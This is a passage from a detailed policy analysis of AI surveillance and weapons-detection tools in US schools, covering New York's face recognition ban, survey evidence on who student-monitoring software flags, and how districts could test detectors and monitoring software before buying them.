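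The commissioner, Betty Rosa, banned face recognition on September 27. The New York State Education Department (2023) concluded that the claimed benefits did not outweigh these concerns, because there was little information about real cases in which the technology had helped prevent violence. Requiring such evidence is sensible for a tool that scans every child, but the ban also blocks the visitor screening that the report had found most defensible, and any trial in New York that might supply the missing evidence. Districts can again decide whether to use other biometric technology, but they must consider privacy, civil rights, effectiveness and parents' views. The earlier moratorium had stopped those uses too, over the objections of the state's school boards association, according to the Security Industry Association's *New York Lifts Ban on Biometric Technologies in K-12 Schools* (2023).

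The ban applies until a commissioner issues a superseding order, and none appears to have done so. Because the required report now exists, a future commissioner could probably lift the ban without action by the legislature. Wallace introduced New York State Assembly's *Assembly Bill A8853* (2024) to write a broader ban into law, and it went to the education committee.

Lockport had already paid $1.4 million for a five-year software license. Its superintendent said in 2023 that the system ran only from January to June 2020, while the court record implies that it was available until December. Schools closed for the pandemic in mid-March, so the system scanned full hallways for about ten weeks. Rosa ordered schools that had bought such systems with state bond money to stop using them, but did not ask for the money back.

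Because the district bought the system first, the state also asked narrower questions. As the cameras went up, the department and the district spent 17 months negotiating a privacy policy, and neither measured how often the software picked out the wrong person. The state could easily have asked these questions in 2016, when the district needed its approval to spend anything.

The late review did protect other districts. At least 11 had applied for state money to buy face recognition. Mackie reported in June 2020 that nearby Depew had bought a one-year subscription to AEGIS but had not yet switched the system on. By then, the board that approved the spending had stopped accepting applications for face recognition.

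## Who is flagged, and what students stop saying

Federal testers can measure how face recognition error rates differ by sex and birthplace because they have photographs of people for whom they know both. No federal agency runs a similar test on software that reads students' writing. The best national evidence on which students that software flags comes from yearly surveys by the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT), in which students report what monitoring at their school has led to.

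### What students say has happened

In summer 2025, CDT surveyed a nationally representative sample of 1,030 students in grades 9 to 12. It concluded that monitoring got students into trouble at school, brought them into contact with the police or outed them no more often than the year before. Outing a student means revealing without their consent that they are LGBTQ+. The 2025 report does not break these consequences down by race, disability or sexual orientation.

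The most recent comparison between groups is therefore from summer 2024, in CDT's *Out of Step* (2025). That survey wave covered 1,316 students, including extra Black and LGBTQ+ students, and weighted the answers to match the national student population. The 1,129 who said their school monitored them picked from a list of things that might have "happened to you or another student at your school". The table shows the share who picked each item. A dash means CDT listed no difference between the groups.

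| Because of monitoring, a student… | All | LGBTQ+ / others | Disability plan / none | Disciplined in past year / not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Got in trouble for something done online | 45% | 55% / 41% | – | 57% / 43% |
| Got in trouble for how they reacted when confronted | 29% | – | 33% / 27% | 41% / 27% |
| Heard from law enforcement | 20% | – | – | 31% / 18% |
| Was outed | 12% | 18% / 10% | 17% / 9% | – |

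The 14-point gap between LGBTQ+ students and others in the first row is too large to be sampling error, though the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 21 points. The last column is harder to interpret, because a student would count as disciplined if the school punished them over an alert.

These figures don't measure how often students are flagged, because a student who only heard about a case picks the same answer as the student it happened to. If a school of 1,500 had a single outing and 180 students heard about it, 12% of the school could truthfully pick that item. LGBTQ+ students are also more likely to hear about an outing, since a student who has just been outed would probably confide in them first, and this may explain some of the gap between 18% and 10%. That explanation works less well for getting in trouble online, which has no particular connection with being LGBTQ+.

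The evidence on race is weaker than the public debate suggests. In 2022, the Center for Democracy & Technology warned that poor, Black and Hispanic students were at greater risk of harm from monitoring. It inferred this from its earlier finding that these students rely more on school-issued devices. Its own survey that year found no significant difference by race in how many students knew of someone contacted by the police or a counselor because of monitoring. But only 348 students answered those questions. If 50 were Black and 200 were white, the survey would often have missed a gap of less than 18 percentage points. The 2024 wave had far more Black students and still listed no racial difference in any of the four consequences, so a very large gap in what students hear about is unlikely. Both surveys could easily have missed a moderate racial gap in how often the software flags students.

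The earlier waves also show that figures for small groups are unstable. In 2022, 29% of LGBTQ+ students reported an outing at their school, but only 78 LGBTQ+ students answered, so the margin of error was about ten points either way. Among all students, the share was 13% in 2022, 19% in 2023 and 12% in 2024. Monitoring hardly changed over those years, so much of the change in the share is probably noise.

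### Students exposed by an alert

In the files that Vancouver's school district released by accident, the reporters Bryan and Lurye found at least six students whose writing about being gay, being transgender or struggling with their gender may have outed them to school officials. One had described transgender slurs and racist bullying in an online survey. Whoever wrote the survey had promised confidentiality: "I am not a mandated reporter, please tell me the whole truth."

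Durham, North Carolina, tried Gaggle in 2021, and most of the staff it surveyed found the software helpful. Then an advocate told the school board about the self-harm alert that had outed a student to an unsupportive family. Glenn Thompson, a senior, described another case to the board. A teacher had promised confidentiality for a mental health assignment, and a classmate was "blindsided" when Gaggle passed something private to school officials. He said nobody in the class, including the teacher, had known the school used Gaggle. In 2023 the board voted to stop using the software, having decided it was not worth the risk of outing students or damaging their trust in adults.

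Even when an alert is accurate, a counselor can tell parents that their child is at risk of suicide without showing them what the student wrote, but only if the school has already decided who reads the full text and what they may share.

Parents and students disagree about whom a school should tell when it learns through monitoring that a student may be LGBTQ+. In the 2022 survey, 53% of students, and 70% of LGBTQ+ students, said the school should tell nobody. Among students, 11% wanted the school to tell the student's parents, compared with 26% of parents.

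### What GoGuardian flagged

EFF, the digital rights group, instead examined what the software reacts to. It reviewed tens of thousands of log entries from ten schools in states including California, Florida, New Mexico, Rhode Island and Texas, which it obtained through public records requests. According to EFF's *GoGuardian*, the logs list the websites each school had approved or blocked, the visits that set off an alert and the keyword responsible.

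EFF judged most of the flagged sites unobjectionable. They included college application pages, counseling and therapy sites, and information about drug abuse and sexual health. The software also flagged sites about Black authors, the Holocaust and the LGBTQ+ rights movement, as well as the Marine Corps' official fitness guide and biographies of the *Shark Tank* cast. It flagged Bible.com because Genesis 3 contains the word "naked".

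These false alarms happen because the software searches a page for listed words, including in source code that the reader never sees, so a student can set off an alert with a word that does not appear on the screen. GoGuardian acknowledges "unnecessary and often times innocuous noise" in its user guides, but EFF says the company defends the false positives as a feature. A broad list misses less, but a counselor with fifty alerts about college websites will be slower to reach one about suicide.

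GoGuardian later said that it had adjusted its keyword list. EFF repeated its review a few months after the first and found "little discernible improvement". Removing "naked" from the list would stop the software from flagging Genesis for that word, but it would also let through some pornographic pages. To tell the two apart, the software has to take account of the rest of the page.

EFF's sample is good evidence that the software flags a great many harmless pages, but it leaves several other questions open:

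- **How often the software errs.** Like any school's alert records, these logs can't give a false-alarm rate.
- **What happens elsewhere.** According to The Record, EFF puts GoGuardian's reach at about 27 million students in 11,500 schools. Ten schools are fewer than one in a thousand of those, and EFF did not draw them at random.
- **Whose choice an alert reflects.** In CDT's 2024 survey, 28% of teachers said that their school filters LGBTQ+ content and 27% said that it filters content about the history of racism. Some alerts on such pages may follow from a district's settings rather than GoGuardian's word list.
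- **Whether the student needed help.** A counseling site is harmless, but a student who visits one at 2 a.m. may be in trouble. An alert about that visit is false if the target is harmful content and may be correct if the target is a student in distress.
- **Who the students were.** A page about gay rights may attract a gay student or a classmate writing a history essay.

EFF has written that monitoring software often disproportionately targets disadvantaged, minority and LGBTQ+ young people. EFF's logs support only the narrower claim that the software flags pages about some of those groups. Students probably read more about their own group than others do, which would make the broader claim true, but showing this would require matching the alerts to students.

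### Three routes to unequal flagging

Account monitoring could treat groups unequally in at least three ways, and each needs a different remedy.

**Biased word lists or models.** A list that includes "gay" or "lesbian" will catch more of what LGBTQ+ students write. A language model can pick up the same bias without a list because it learns from examples that people have labeled. If the labelers read a dialect or a slang phrase as aggressive, the model will learn to classify it that way. *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth* warns that students from historically marginalized groups may face more flags for this reason, but it examined company websites and did not test any software. It also found that only 6 of the 14 companies report having human reviewers, who might catch such mistakes or share the labelers' prejudices.

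**Reliance on school devices.** A student who owns a laptop or a phone does much of their private writing where the school can't see it. If the software raises one false alert per 1,000 hours of use, a student who uses a school laptop only for schoolwork, 500 hours a year, will set off one every two years. A student who has no other computer and uses it for 1,500 hours a year will set off three in the same period, even though the software treats both identically. Twelve of the 14 companies monitor students around the clock, so hours at home count as much as hours at school.

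CDT first made this argument from its 2021 teacher survey. According to THE Journal's *Student Device Monitoring a Threat to LGBTQI+ Students, Student Expression* (2021), 71% of teachers reported monitoring on school-issued devices and 16% on students' own. The gap has since narrowed because programs such as Gaggle monitor school accounts even when students use them on home computers. In 2025, 29% of teachers at schools with monitoring said it covered personal devices. Students at those schools were more likely to report most of the consequences CDT asked about. This is consistent with more monitored hours producing more alerts, though schools that monitor personal devices may also be stricter in general.

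**Unequal responses by adults.** Two students can set off the same alert and get different treatment, because one administrator calls a parent and another calls the police. The survey result on disability may reflect this. Students with a disability plan were no more likely than other students to report that someone got in trouble for what they did online, but they were more likely to report that someone got in trouble for how they reacted when confronted. Some disabilities make it harder to stay calm in a principal's office. A six-point gap in secondhand reports is weak evidence, but a school could easily check its own discipline records for the same pattern.

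A higher alert rate does not by itself prove that any of these is at work. LGBTQ+ students are more likely than their peers to have depression and suicidal thoughts, so accurate software would flag more of them. If one group of 1,000 students has 200 at risk and another group of 1,000 has 100, software that flags 80% of the students at risk and 5% of the rest would flag 200 students in the first group and 125 in the second. The first group would get 60% more alerts even though the software had the same detection and false-alarm rates for both, so the fair comparison is between false-alarm rates.

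| Route | What a district's data would show | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Biased words or model | More false alerts per 1,000 harmless items for one group | Changing the list or the model |
| Reliance on school devices | The same rate per item, but more items scanned per student | Scanning less outside school hours |
| Adults' responses | Harsher outcomes for similar alerts | Fixed rules for responding, and training |

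Counting the items scanned, the false alerts and the outcomes for each group of students would separate these. The vendor knows how much it scanned. The district records students' race and disability status and often their family income, and staff record what they did about each alert. Joining these records would require little new data collection. A district could do it internally and publish only totals, leaving out groups so small that readers could identify a student.

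Staff judgments could bias the comparison. If administrators take a Black student's joke more seriously than a white student's, they will record the joke as a real threat, and the software's false-alarm rate for Black students will look lower than it is. To avoid this, people who cannot see the student's name should judge a random sample of alerts a second time.

Schools should not try to record which students are LGBTQ+, since a leaked list would do more damage than the alerts. A tester could instead run the same diary entry through the software twice, changing only "boyfriend" to "girlfriend", and compare the scores. CDT could also ask students separately about what happened to them and what they heard about others, so that its surveys would roughly measure how often individual students are affected.

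### What students hold back

The most detailed national figures on self-censorship are from CDT's 2022 survey. Among the 348 students who said their school monitored them, 48% agreed that they do not share their true thoughts or ideas online because they know the school may be watching, down from 58% a year earlier. The share who said they were more careful about what they searched for barely changed, from 80% to 78%.

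Some groups reported holding back more than others:

| Do not share true thoughts because of monitoring | Group | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Students with learning differences (92 students) | 60% | 45% |
| Students with physical disabilities (48 students) | 67% | 46% |
| Boys compared with girls | 56% | 42% |

The two disability groups are small, and some students may belong to both. The result for boys is a reason not to assume that only vulnerable students hold back, or that everything held back is worth hearing. Some of these boys may be keeping crude jokes off their school accounts, which most teachers would welcome.

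The search figure has the same problem. A student who stops looking for pornography on a school laptop counts as "more careful", and federal law requires schools that get E-rate discounts to block it anyway. A chilling effect is the loss of lawful speech or searches, such as a question about depression, and CDT did not ask students how often they avoided those. It did ask teachers, and 66% agreed that students who know they are monitored are less likely to visit sites that might help them, such as mental health resources. Teachers see only part of what students do online, so this is an informed guess.

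Zoe Reiland, a student in Owasso, Oklahoma, stopped searching for anything personal on her school Chromebook after learning about Gaggle, including questions about her period. She did not want to be called into the office for it. "I was too scared to be curious," she told Bryan and Lurye. The student journalists in Lawrence said they were also wary of what they wrote in email.

This evidence is all self-reported. People remember their own caution imperfectly, and a survey that mentions monitoring may prompt them to report more caution. A district could measure behavior fairly easily, because school web filters already log which sites students visit. It could count visits to health and counseling pages, without names, before and after telling students about new monitoring, and compare schools that started monitoring in different months. A drop would not prove that students went without help,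 because they might have switched to their phones, but it would be more worrying if it were concentrated among students without another device.

A small experiment could test whether monitoring changes what students disclose. A school could give all its students an anonymous health questionnaire and randomly assign half to answer on a monitored school account and half on paper. If, for example, 20% reported suicidal thoughts on paper but only 12% did on the account, monitoring or the fear of it would probably be keeping some students from reporting what the software is meant to detect. Students might trust paper more for other reasons, so a third group answering on an unmonitored device would make the result clearer.

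### The students and parents who support monitoring

Most parents and many students accept monitoring. In 2022, 63% of parents and 68% of teachers agreed that its benefits outweigh privacy concerns, and only 29% of students called it unfair for schools to monitor school-provided devices. In 2024, 62% of parents and 49% of students were comfortable with monitoring, and by 2025 majorities of both groups were.

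Dacia Foster, whose daughter Bryn set off a false alarm in Vancouver with a short story, called the leak of student files "not good at all" but also wanted to see shootings and suicides prevented. Bryn was glad the school was being careful but thought it could be "a bit much". Chele Pierce, a counselor at another Vancouver school, values even the weaker alerts because they give her a reason to meet students she doesn't know. These are sensible views from people who have seen the software's mistakes, so not all support for it comes from ignorance.

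The support has limits that schools often ignore. It is strongest for preventing violence and spotting mental health crises. In 2022, nearly eight in ten parents and students were comfortable with monitoring to prevent violence, and 73% of parents and 66% of students were comfortable with it to spot a mental health crisis. But 78% of teachers at schools with monitoring said it had flagged students for breaking rules, compared with 54% who said it had led to a referral to a counselor or similar help. Teachers may see more of the classroom alerts than the confidential ones, which would exaggerate the difference. Among parents, 59% agreed that using monitoring for discipline could do students long-term harm.

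Support also falls sharply when monitoring is constant. In 2022, 63% of students were comfortable with monitoring during school hours, and 30% were comfortable with it all the time. Among parents, the figures were 73% and 48%. The students who report the most trouble from monitoring are also the least comfortable with it. In 2024, among students at schools that monitor, 38% of LGBTQ+ students were comfortable with it, compared with 60% of others. A survey average can therefore show that most students are comfortable even when a minority has good reason to object.

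Gaggle's chief executive, Jeff Patterson, argues that school computers are the wrong place for private exploration. He says a school may be held liable for a threat made on its system, and that for students who want open expression, "it really can't happen on the school system's computers." EFF, which opposes the software, also advises students to keep personal accounts and messages on a personal device. Both positions work for students who have a personal device, but EFF acknowledges that some students can use only the school's computer. In Owasso, Zoe Reiland's father asked whether she could bring her own laptop instead, and the district refused.

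## Tests that would have exposed the failures before purchase

Lockport and Lawrence learned how their tools behaved only after paying for them. Hempfield Area High School, near Pittsburgh, learned this during a trial and is getting its money back.

In December 2025 the school installed gun sensors from CurvePoint, a company spun out of Carnegie Mellon University. Small devices at five doorways send out Wi-Fi signals and measure how people and their belongings disturb them. Software looks for the pattern of a hidden weapon. Reese (2025), in *Hempfield Area joins Chartiers Valley in piloting AI weapon detector*, reported that installation was free for the 15 pilot districts and that Hempfield would pay $60,000 a year for monitoring. Districts would sign a final contract only if the system met performance targets. CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, said the system had identified concealed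 weapons in laboratory tests with 95% accuracy and a 4% false-positive rate.

The school's software kept confusing binders, metal water bottles and battery packs with weapons, according to TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026). The district had hoped that 95% accuracy would make it the school's main security system. "It's not near 95%, I could tell you that much," said the superintendent, Mark Holtzman. By November 2026 the school had turned the sensors off without ever putting them into full use.

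Smith said that Hempfield had been a test site rather than an "operational deployment", and blamed "environmental challenges that affect reliability and consistency". A trial should reveal such problems, since the product was meant for schools, where students carry binders. He added that CurvePoint was not yet supporting operational use anywhere. Holtzman said the district was open to testing the technology again.

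The trial worked as a screening test because the district had a performance target, could back out, and never relied on the new sensors for protection. It kept its OpenGate walk-through detectors and in September 2026 bought five more for its elementary schools with $121,000 from an existing federal safety grant, according to WPXI's *Hempfield Area School District is adding weapons detection systems* (2026). Hempfield had also tested the OpenGate detectors before buying them. Maruca's *Hempfield Area moves forward with weapons detector trial at high school* describes a test in February 2024, and the district bought six units that July.

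The trial had two weaknesses that other schools should avoid. Published accounts give no counts, so other districts can't tell how far the sensors fell short. The target was also too easy. At a false-alarm rate of 4%, a school with 1,000 students would get about 40 false alarms every morning. If students carried a gun on 9 of 180,000 entries a year, a sensor that caught 95% of the guns would raise about 840 false alarms for each gun it found.

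### How to run a trial

A school can measure false alarms on ordinary school days, when there are plenty of harmless people and objects, and missed weapons in staged tests. The steps below apply to cameras and walk-through gates.

1. **Write down the limits first.** The district sets the lowest sensitivity and the highest false-alarm rate it will accept, and defines what counts as a false alarm. Otherwise it will be tempted to accept whatever the trial finds.
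2. **Freeze the software.** The vendor may improve the product during a trial, but the results should count only from the last change. CBS News' *How AI technology could help Pittsburgh-area schools enhance security* reported that Hempfield's system would spend 30 to 60 days collecting data and training as students entered. Results from that period would describe a product that was still changing.
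3. **Run a silent trial in the real building.** The tool runs for several weeks, covering evening events and dress-up days as well as normal mornings, and existing security stays in place. One trained person sees the alerts and can step in if a gun is visible. Nobody else receives them.
4. **Log every alert.** The log records the time, place, score, image and setting, what the reviewer decided and what the object turned out to be. It also records when the system was down.
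5. **Stage tests with inert props.** Adult testers carry props and harmless look-alikes past the cameras or through the gates when no students are there. The police know about the test in advance, and any automatic link to them is off. Someone independent of the vendor chooses the objects and their order, and the vendor's reviewers don't know which alerts are tests.
6. **Break down the results.** For cameras, the important differences are lighting, clothing, skin tone and type of object. For gates, height, build and walking speed matter more than appearance. NIST found that each can change a metal detector's signal.

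Every result must come from the same sensitivity setting. Otherwise, a vendor could demonstrate detection at a high setting and few false alarms during morning arrival at a low one. Evolv's own *Key Considerations for Testing Weapons Detection Systems* advises buyers to judge detection together with nuisance alerts and the work of resolving them.

The false-alarm limit should depend on what staff must do after an alert. Three people searching bags for 30 minutes, at one minute per search, can handle 90 alerts. In a school of 1,000 students, the limit is then at most 9% of entries, and a careful school would set it lower.

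If alerts went straight to the police, even one false alarm a year might be too many. At the same school, that is one in 180,000 entries, a rate too low for any trial of reasonable length to confirm. A district should therefore have a person check every alert from a gate before it reaches the police, however well the trial goes.

### How many tests are enough

A single successful demonstration is weak evidence. CurvePoint's system detected a handgun in a student's bag during a demonstration at Chartiers Valley, another Pittsburgh-area district that was testing it, according to WPXI's *Chartiers Valley Tests Wi-Fi-based weapon detection in school safety pilot*. One detection in one try shows, with 95% confidence, only that the system's sensitivity is above 5%.

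To show with 95% confidence that its sensitivity is at least 95%, a detector needs 59 detections in 59 tries. A detector whose true sensitivity was exactly 95% would do that with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%, and a less sensitive one would do it less often. With 58 tries the probability is just over 5%, so 58 are not enough.

A single miss fails the 59-try test, and good detectors sometimes miss. A longer test can allow a few misses and still support the same conclusion.

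| Tries | Misses allowed | Chance that a 98% detector passes | Chance that a 99% detector passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 30% | 55% |
| 124 | 2 | 55% | 87% |
| 181 | 4 | 70% | 96% |

The school must choose the row before testing starts. If the detector misses one of the first 59 tries and the vendor asks for 65 more, the extra tries give the detector a second chance to pass, and the confidence level no longer holds.

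The tries also need variety, because carrying the same prop past the same camera 59 times shows only how the software handles one scene. A tester could use four weapon props, three skin tones, two kinds of clothing and two lighting conditions, which makes 48 combinations. Five tries of each come to 240, or about eight hours of work at two minutes per try. Each prop then gets 60 tries, each skin tone 80 and each lighting condition 120, which is enough to report a separate result for each group. Five tries are too few to judge any single combination, so a cluster of misses in one calls for more tests.

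If a tool raises no false alarms in *n* independent harmless trials, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. ASTM (1997), an older standard for metal detectors, is consistent with this rule, stating that 20 passes without an alarm show a false-alarm probability below 0.15. So if a vendor walks 20 employees through a gate without an alarm, the gate could still raise nearly 150 false alarms per 1,000 students.

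A school can measure the false-alarm rate much more precisely because its students carry harmless items through the gate every morning. Three alarm-free mornings with 1,000 students would put the rate below about 0.1% if every entry were an independent trial. But the same students bring the same laptops each day, so a few weeks of testing would be safer. If the gate gives false alarms as often as Hempfield's sensors seem to have done, one morning may be enough to reject it. Staff don't need to search every flagged bag to estimate the rate, because nearly all the alerts will be false.

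### What existing standards require

Standards for walk-through metal detectors already contain some of these ideas. *Walk-Through Metal Detectors for Use in Concealed Weapon and Contraband Detection* (Paulter, 2003) sets out the US Justice Department's requirements. Testers first find the test object and position that give the weakest signal, and the detector must then detect that object 50 times in a row. At the same settings, it must also stay silent in at least 20 of 25 passes with harmless items.

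The ban on readjustment is the most useful part for schools, because the same setting must pass both tests. Fifty detections in a row show a sensitivity of at least 94% in the hardest case, short of the 100% that the standard names. A detector that alarms on one harmless item in five can still pass, and that many false alarms would be exhausting at a school door.

ASTM's newer *Standard Performance Specifications and Test Methods for Walk-Through Metal Detectors* (2022) uses stand-in objects instead of real weapons. It describes its requirements as a baseline and encourages buyers to add their own. For a school, the obvious addition is a test with laptops, binders and water bottles. The *Discriminative Metal Detection Systems Test Method*, from Britain's NPSA, covers products that are closer to Evolv Express and screen crowds without making people empty their pockets. It standardizes how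 to test them but sets no pass mark, so buyers have to decide for themselves what is good enough.

The National Academies published a fuller model, a testing protocol for airport explosives detectors. It has the Federal Aviation Administration weigh the detection rate, the false-alarm rate and the number of bags processed, and it allows tests with passengers' actual bags at an airport. Schools have no equivalent agency to evaluate detectors for them.

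None of these standards covers software that looks for guns on camera or reads students' writing. SecurityInfoWatch reported in August 2026 that two industry bodies, ASIS and the Security Industry Association, were still developing guidelines. Vendors' figures therefore often come from their own tests. In StateScoop's *New gun-detection system uses Wi-Fi to sense concealed weapons*, Smith said nobody had independently audited CurvePoint's system. Chad Marlow of the ACLU challenged the company to pay an outside examiner and publish all the data.

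### Testing software that reads student writing

Account monitoring needs a different test, because a district can't stage a suicidal student, but it does have a large store of past student writing. In the simplest design, the district runs the software on one past month of student files and messages, and two counselors separately judge every alert without seeing the software's score. A third counselor decides when they disagree.

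Lawrence's figures imply fewer than one false alert per 13,000 items, so a small random sample of, say, 2,000 essays would probably produce none, and the software would look perfect. A full month of monitoring in Lawrence would have produced about 120 alerts, roughly 80 of them nonissues. That is enough for a district to estimate precision, the share of alerts that point to real problems, to within about eight percentage points.

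Missed threats are harder to count because nobody can read millions of items that the software passed over. Two smaller samples would help:

- **Known cases.** Counselors collect writing by students who they already know were in danger, and the district checks how much of it the software flags. Fifty-nine such items, all flagged, would meet the 95% standard. A small district would have to pool cases with others, and the sample would still leave out students whose danger nobody noticed.
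- **Near misses.** Counselors read several hundred items that scored just below the alert threshold. If many are serious, the threshold is too high.

Because this test searches students' private writing, its design should include privacy safeguards. The software should run inside the district's own systems, and the vendor should receive no copies of the writing. Staff should remove names and other identifying details before counselors read anything. One person should hold the key that links each item to a student and use it only if a reader finds someone who may still be in danger. The district should tell families about the test beforehand and let them opt out. It should also keep student newspapers' files out of the sample and delete everything except the totals when the test ends.

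Removing names can't fully protect a student who describes a recognizable family crisis. A district could instead ask older students to donate their writing, but the volunteers would probably leave out the most sensitive pieces, which would make the results less useful.

### Drills of the whole path

A tool can pass every test above and still fail when people act on its alerts. CBS News reported that, according to Evolv, its scanner alerted on a student's backpack in Ambridge, Pennsylvania, but the district failed to find the gun inside. If Evolv's account is right, that alert would have counted as a success in a test of the scanner alone. The school later asked students not to bring three-ring binders because the scanner couldn't distinguish them from weapons.

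Kenneth Trump, the school safety consultant, made a related point when he urged states to pause before requiring detectors. He told Education Week's *Another use of AI pushed in K-12* (2026) that schools need a great deal of staffing, training and accountability to run them properly. Drills show whether a school has these. A useful set would include:

- **A bag search.** An adult tester brings an inert prop through the gate after hours, and the usual staff search the bag. The drill measures whether they find it and how long they take.
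- **A cancelled alert.** The safety office sends a test alert to everyone on the normal list, cancels it, and records who notices the cancellation and who would have called the police.
- **A doubtful image.** The vendor's reviewers get a harmless look-alike, and the drill shows whether anyone calls the school before an alert goes to the police.
- **A student asking for help.** Staff use a test account to email a counselor about feeling suicidal, late on a Friday. The drill shows whether the message arrives, who gets the alert and how soon someone phones.

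Every officer and dispatcher on duty must know about the weapon drills in advance, because an armed officer surprised by a drill could hurt someone.

One drill with one principal proves little. If one recipient in five overlooks a cancelled alert, the safety office needs to test 14 of them to have a 95% chance of catching at least one who does. People also behave more carefully when they suspect a drill, so a perfect result is weaker evidence than a failure.

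### Which failures testing would have caught

| Failure | Most useful test | Test that would have missed it | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenwood: police respond to a cancelled alert | Cancelled-alert drill | Any test of the software alone | Fairly high |
| Florida: reviewer approves a clarinet | Staged look-alikes sent to reviewers | Silent trial at one school | Moderate |
| Antioch: gun never seen | Check of camera coverage | Laboratory test of the software | Very high for the gap, low for the outcome |
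| Utica: scanner misses a knife | Staged passes with knife props | Silent trial | High |
| Schools with Evolv: laptop and binder alarms | Silent trial | Walk-through with empty pockets | Very high |
| Lawrence: most alerts nonissues | One month of past writing | Vendor's customer survey | Very high |
| Tennessee: arrest over a joke | Rehearsal with staff and police | Software test | Moderate |
| Vancouver: exposed files | Opening a link without logging in | Any accuracy test | Near certain |
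| Lockport: broom handles | Silent trial, staged look-alikes | Audit of copied figures | High |

The Kenwood row would look different if the question were whether Omnilert's alerts were usually right. A trial at Kenwood alone would have shown almost nothing, because even if the district received 9,000 alerts in two years, an average school got only about two a month. At that volume, all 165 schools together would have produced about 375 a month. If none of 300 alerts involved a gun, the district could have concluded that probably fewer than 1% of Omnilert's alerts did. It could then have decided, before going live, to keep principals and school officers off the alert list.

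Testers at Lawton Chiles would probably not have thought of a boy in camouflage with a clarinet, but they could have shown ZeroEyes' reviewers a few dozen umbrellas, tripods and instruments held in awkward poses. If the reviewers had forwarded several, the district would have known that "verified" did not mean certain. It could then have required a phone call to the front office before anyone acted on an alert, though it might not have done so.

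At Antioch, someone could have walked through every room at little cost with a list of the cameras that run the software and marked the places they don't cover. That would have exposed the gap in the cafeteria before the software went live, but closing it might not have saved anyone, because the shooting lasted 17 seconds.

A handful of staged attempts to carry a large knife through Evolv's scanner would have been enough to expose its weakness. In unpublished NCS4 results, the scanner detected large knives about 58% of the time. At that rate, five attempts would include at least one miss 93% of the time, and ten would do so more than 99% of the time. The odds in Utica could have been better or worse, since the setting and knife may have differed from those in the NCS4 exercise. A fair test would also have shown a strength of the product, since IPVM found Express better than traditional detectors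 at ignoring keys and phones, according to the ACLU of Florida.

In Lawrence, testing the software on a month of past student writing would have revealed the alerts about nonissues, and including photography portfolios would probably have revealed the trouble with student art. The test would not have shown that student journalists feared for their sources, or that students would start asking each other what might get flagged. Those problems come from the scanning itself, however accurate it is. The district could have learned about them by asking students, including those who worked on its student newspapers.

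The Tennessee girl's message would probably have counted as a correct alert in a software test because the words were alarming. If administrators, police and lawyers had rehearsed with a similar message, they would have had to decide in advance whether the state's reporting law covered it, though they might still have chosen to report it.

A school could not have tested the racial gap in the error rates of Lockport's software. If the false-match rate for Black women was 1 in 9,400 comparisons, confirming a rate that low would take about 28,000 comparisons without an error. Comparing 240 volunteers with one another would produce that many pairs, but each person would appear in many of them, so the test would need even more people. Only a laboratory with a large photograph collection and the exact version of the software could do it properly.

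### Cost, rare events and delay

Small districts can't afford a laboratory, but much of this testing needs only staff time. The 240 staged tries take a day, and the silent trial mostly needs one person's attention. Skipping the tests can cost far more. After the stabbing, Utica shelved $3.7 million of Evolv equipment and bought much cheaper metal detectors, according to Louisville Public Media (2023).

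Districts can also share the expensive parts of testing. Omnilert says its technology is in more than 600 schools across 50 districts, according to Matthews. If a thorough outside test cost $100,000, those districts could split it for $2,000 each. A state could also arrange one shared test of each product its grants pay for. Each school would still need its own silent trial and coverage check, because lighting, doors and students' belongings differ. Districts can also lend each other equipment. After a gunshot at a football game in August 2026, South Allegheny borrowed detectors from Hempfield until its own arrived, according to the Pennsylvania House Democrats.

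Real guns are too rare for a trial to rely on encountering one, so testers use props. These staged tests probably overstate a detector's performance, because a tester following a script is easier to detect than a frightened teenager or a determined attacker. They also can't show whether a detector deters anyone or prevents a shooting. But a detector that fails against a cooperative tester will not do better against an attacker, so a failed test is stronger evidence than a passed one.

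The most serious objection to testing before purchase is the delay. Kansas legislator Kristey Williams argued that student safety could not wait for standard bidding when she defended a provision that in effect limited state money to ZeroEyes, Fortune (2024) reported. Chartiers Valley's superintendent, Daniel Castagna, told StateScoop that CurvePoint's system was the only one he had been offered that could stop violence before it happened. Shootings can also happen while schools deliberate, as in Montgomery County, Maryland, where SecurityInfoWatch reported one that came a day after a detector pilot, at a school the pilot did not include.

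The K-12 School Shooting Database recorded 336 incidents in 2024, including shots that hit school property and guns brandished with intent to harm. The country has roughly 100,000 public schools, so a two-month delay at one school carries about a 1 in 1,800 chance of such an incident. Nationwide, about 56 incidents would occur in the same two months. A detector would have prevented only some of them, perhaps few, but a state that makes every school wait should take the combined risk seriously.

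Schools can get most of the benefit while they are still testing. From the first morning, a school can search bags when a new gate alerts and measure the false alarms, because a mistaken search does limited harm. A camera system can send its alerts to a trained safety office from the start, but automatic calls to the police should wait. Hempfield lost no protection during its trial because its older detectors were still running. A school with no detectors can borrow some or search bags by hand in the meantime.

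## Disclosure, contracts and law: what each would have caught

Hempfield could stop using CurvePoint's sensors because its agreement allowed it to. No federal rule requires other schools to run a trial like Hempfield's, or vendors to publish how often their products are wrong. A school that wants to know how a tool has performed elsewhere has to rely on the vendor, records that other districts release, and the press.

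### What schools and the public can see

For *School-Based Online Surveillance of Youth*, three researchers at the University of California San Diego measured how much account-monitoring companies disclose. They searched a database of government purchases and an index of education technology, found 169 possible companies, and kept the 14 that monitor students online and link alerts to students' names. Two people then coded the content of each company's website between February and June 2024.

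| Information | Websites that omitted it or left it unclear, of 14 |
|---|---|
| Price | 13 |
| How the software generates alerts | 4 |
| How the company gets access to students' data | 3 |

Sergeant Laboratories published almost nothing and declined to tell the researchers more. Six of the 14 companies explained how schools could apply for government grants to pay for the software.

The most serious gap in disclosure is accuracy. According to UC San Diego's *Study Finds That School-Based Online Surveillance Companies Monitor Students 24/7*, most of the companies studied publish little or no information about potential error rates, their algorithms or what they do to reduce bias. A school can get a price by phone, but it may not be able to get an error rate that way, because the vendor may never have measured one in schools.

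A company's website is also an unreliable guide to what the company does. The study lists Gaggle among the companies without a human review team, although Gaggle told three senators that people check its alerts. If Gaggle is right, at least seven of the 14 companies use reviewers, not the six the study counted. Either the site was unclear or the coders made a mistake, and a superintendent comparing products could easily be misled too.

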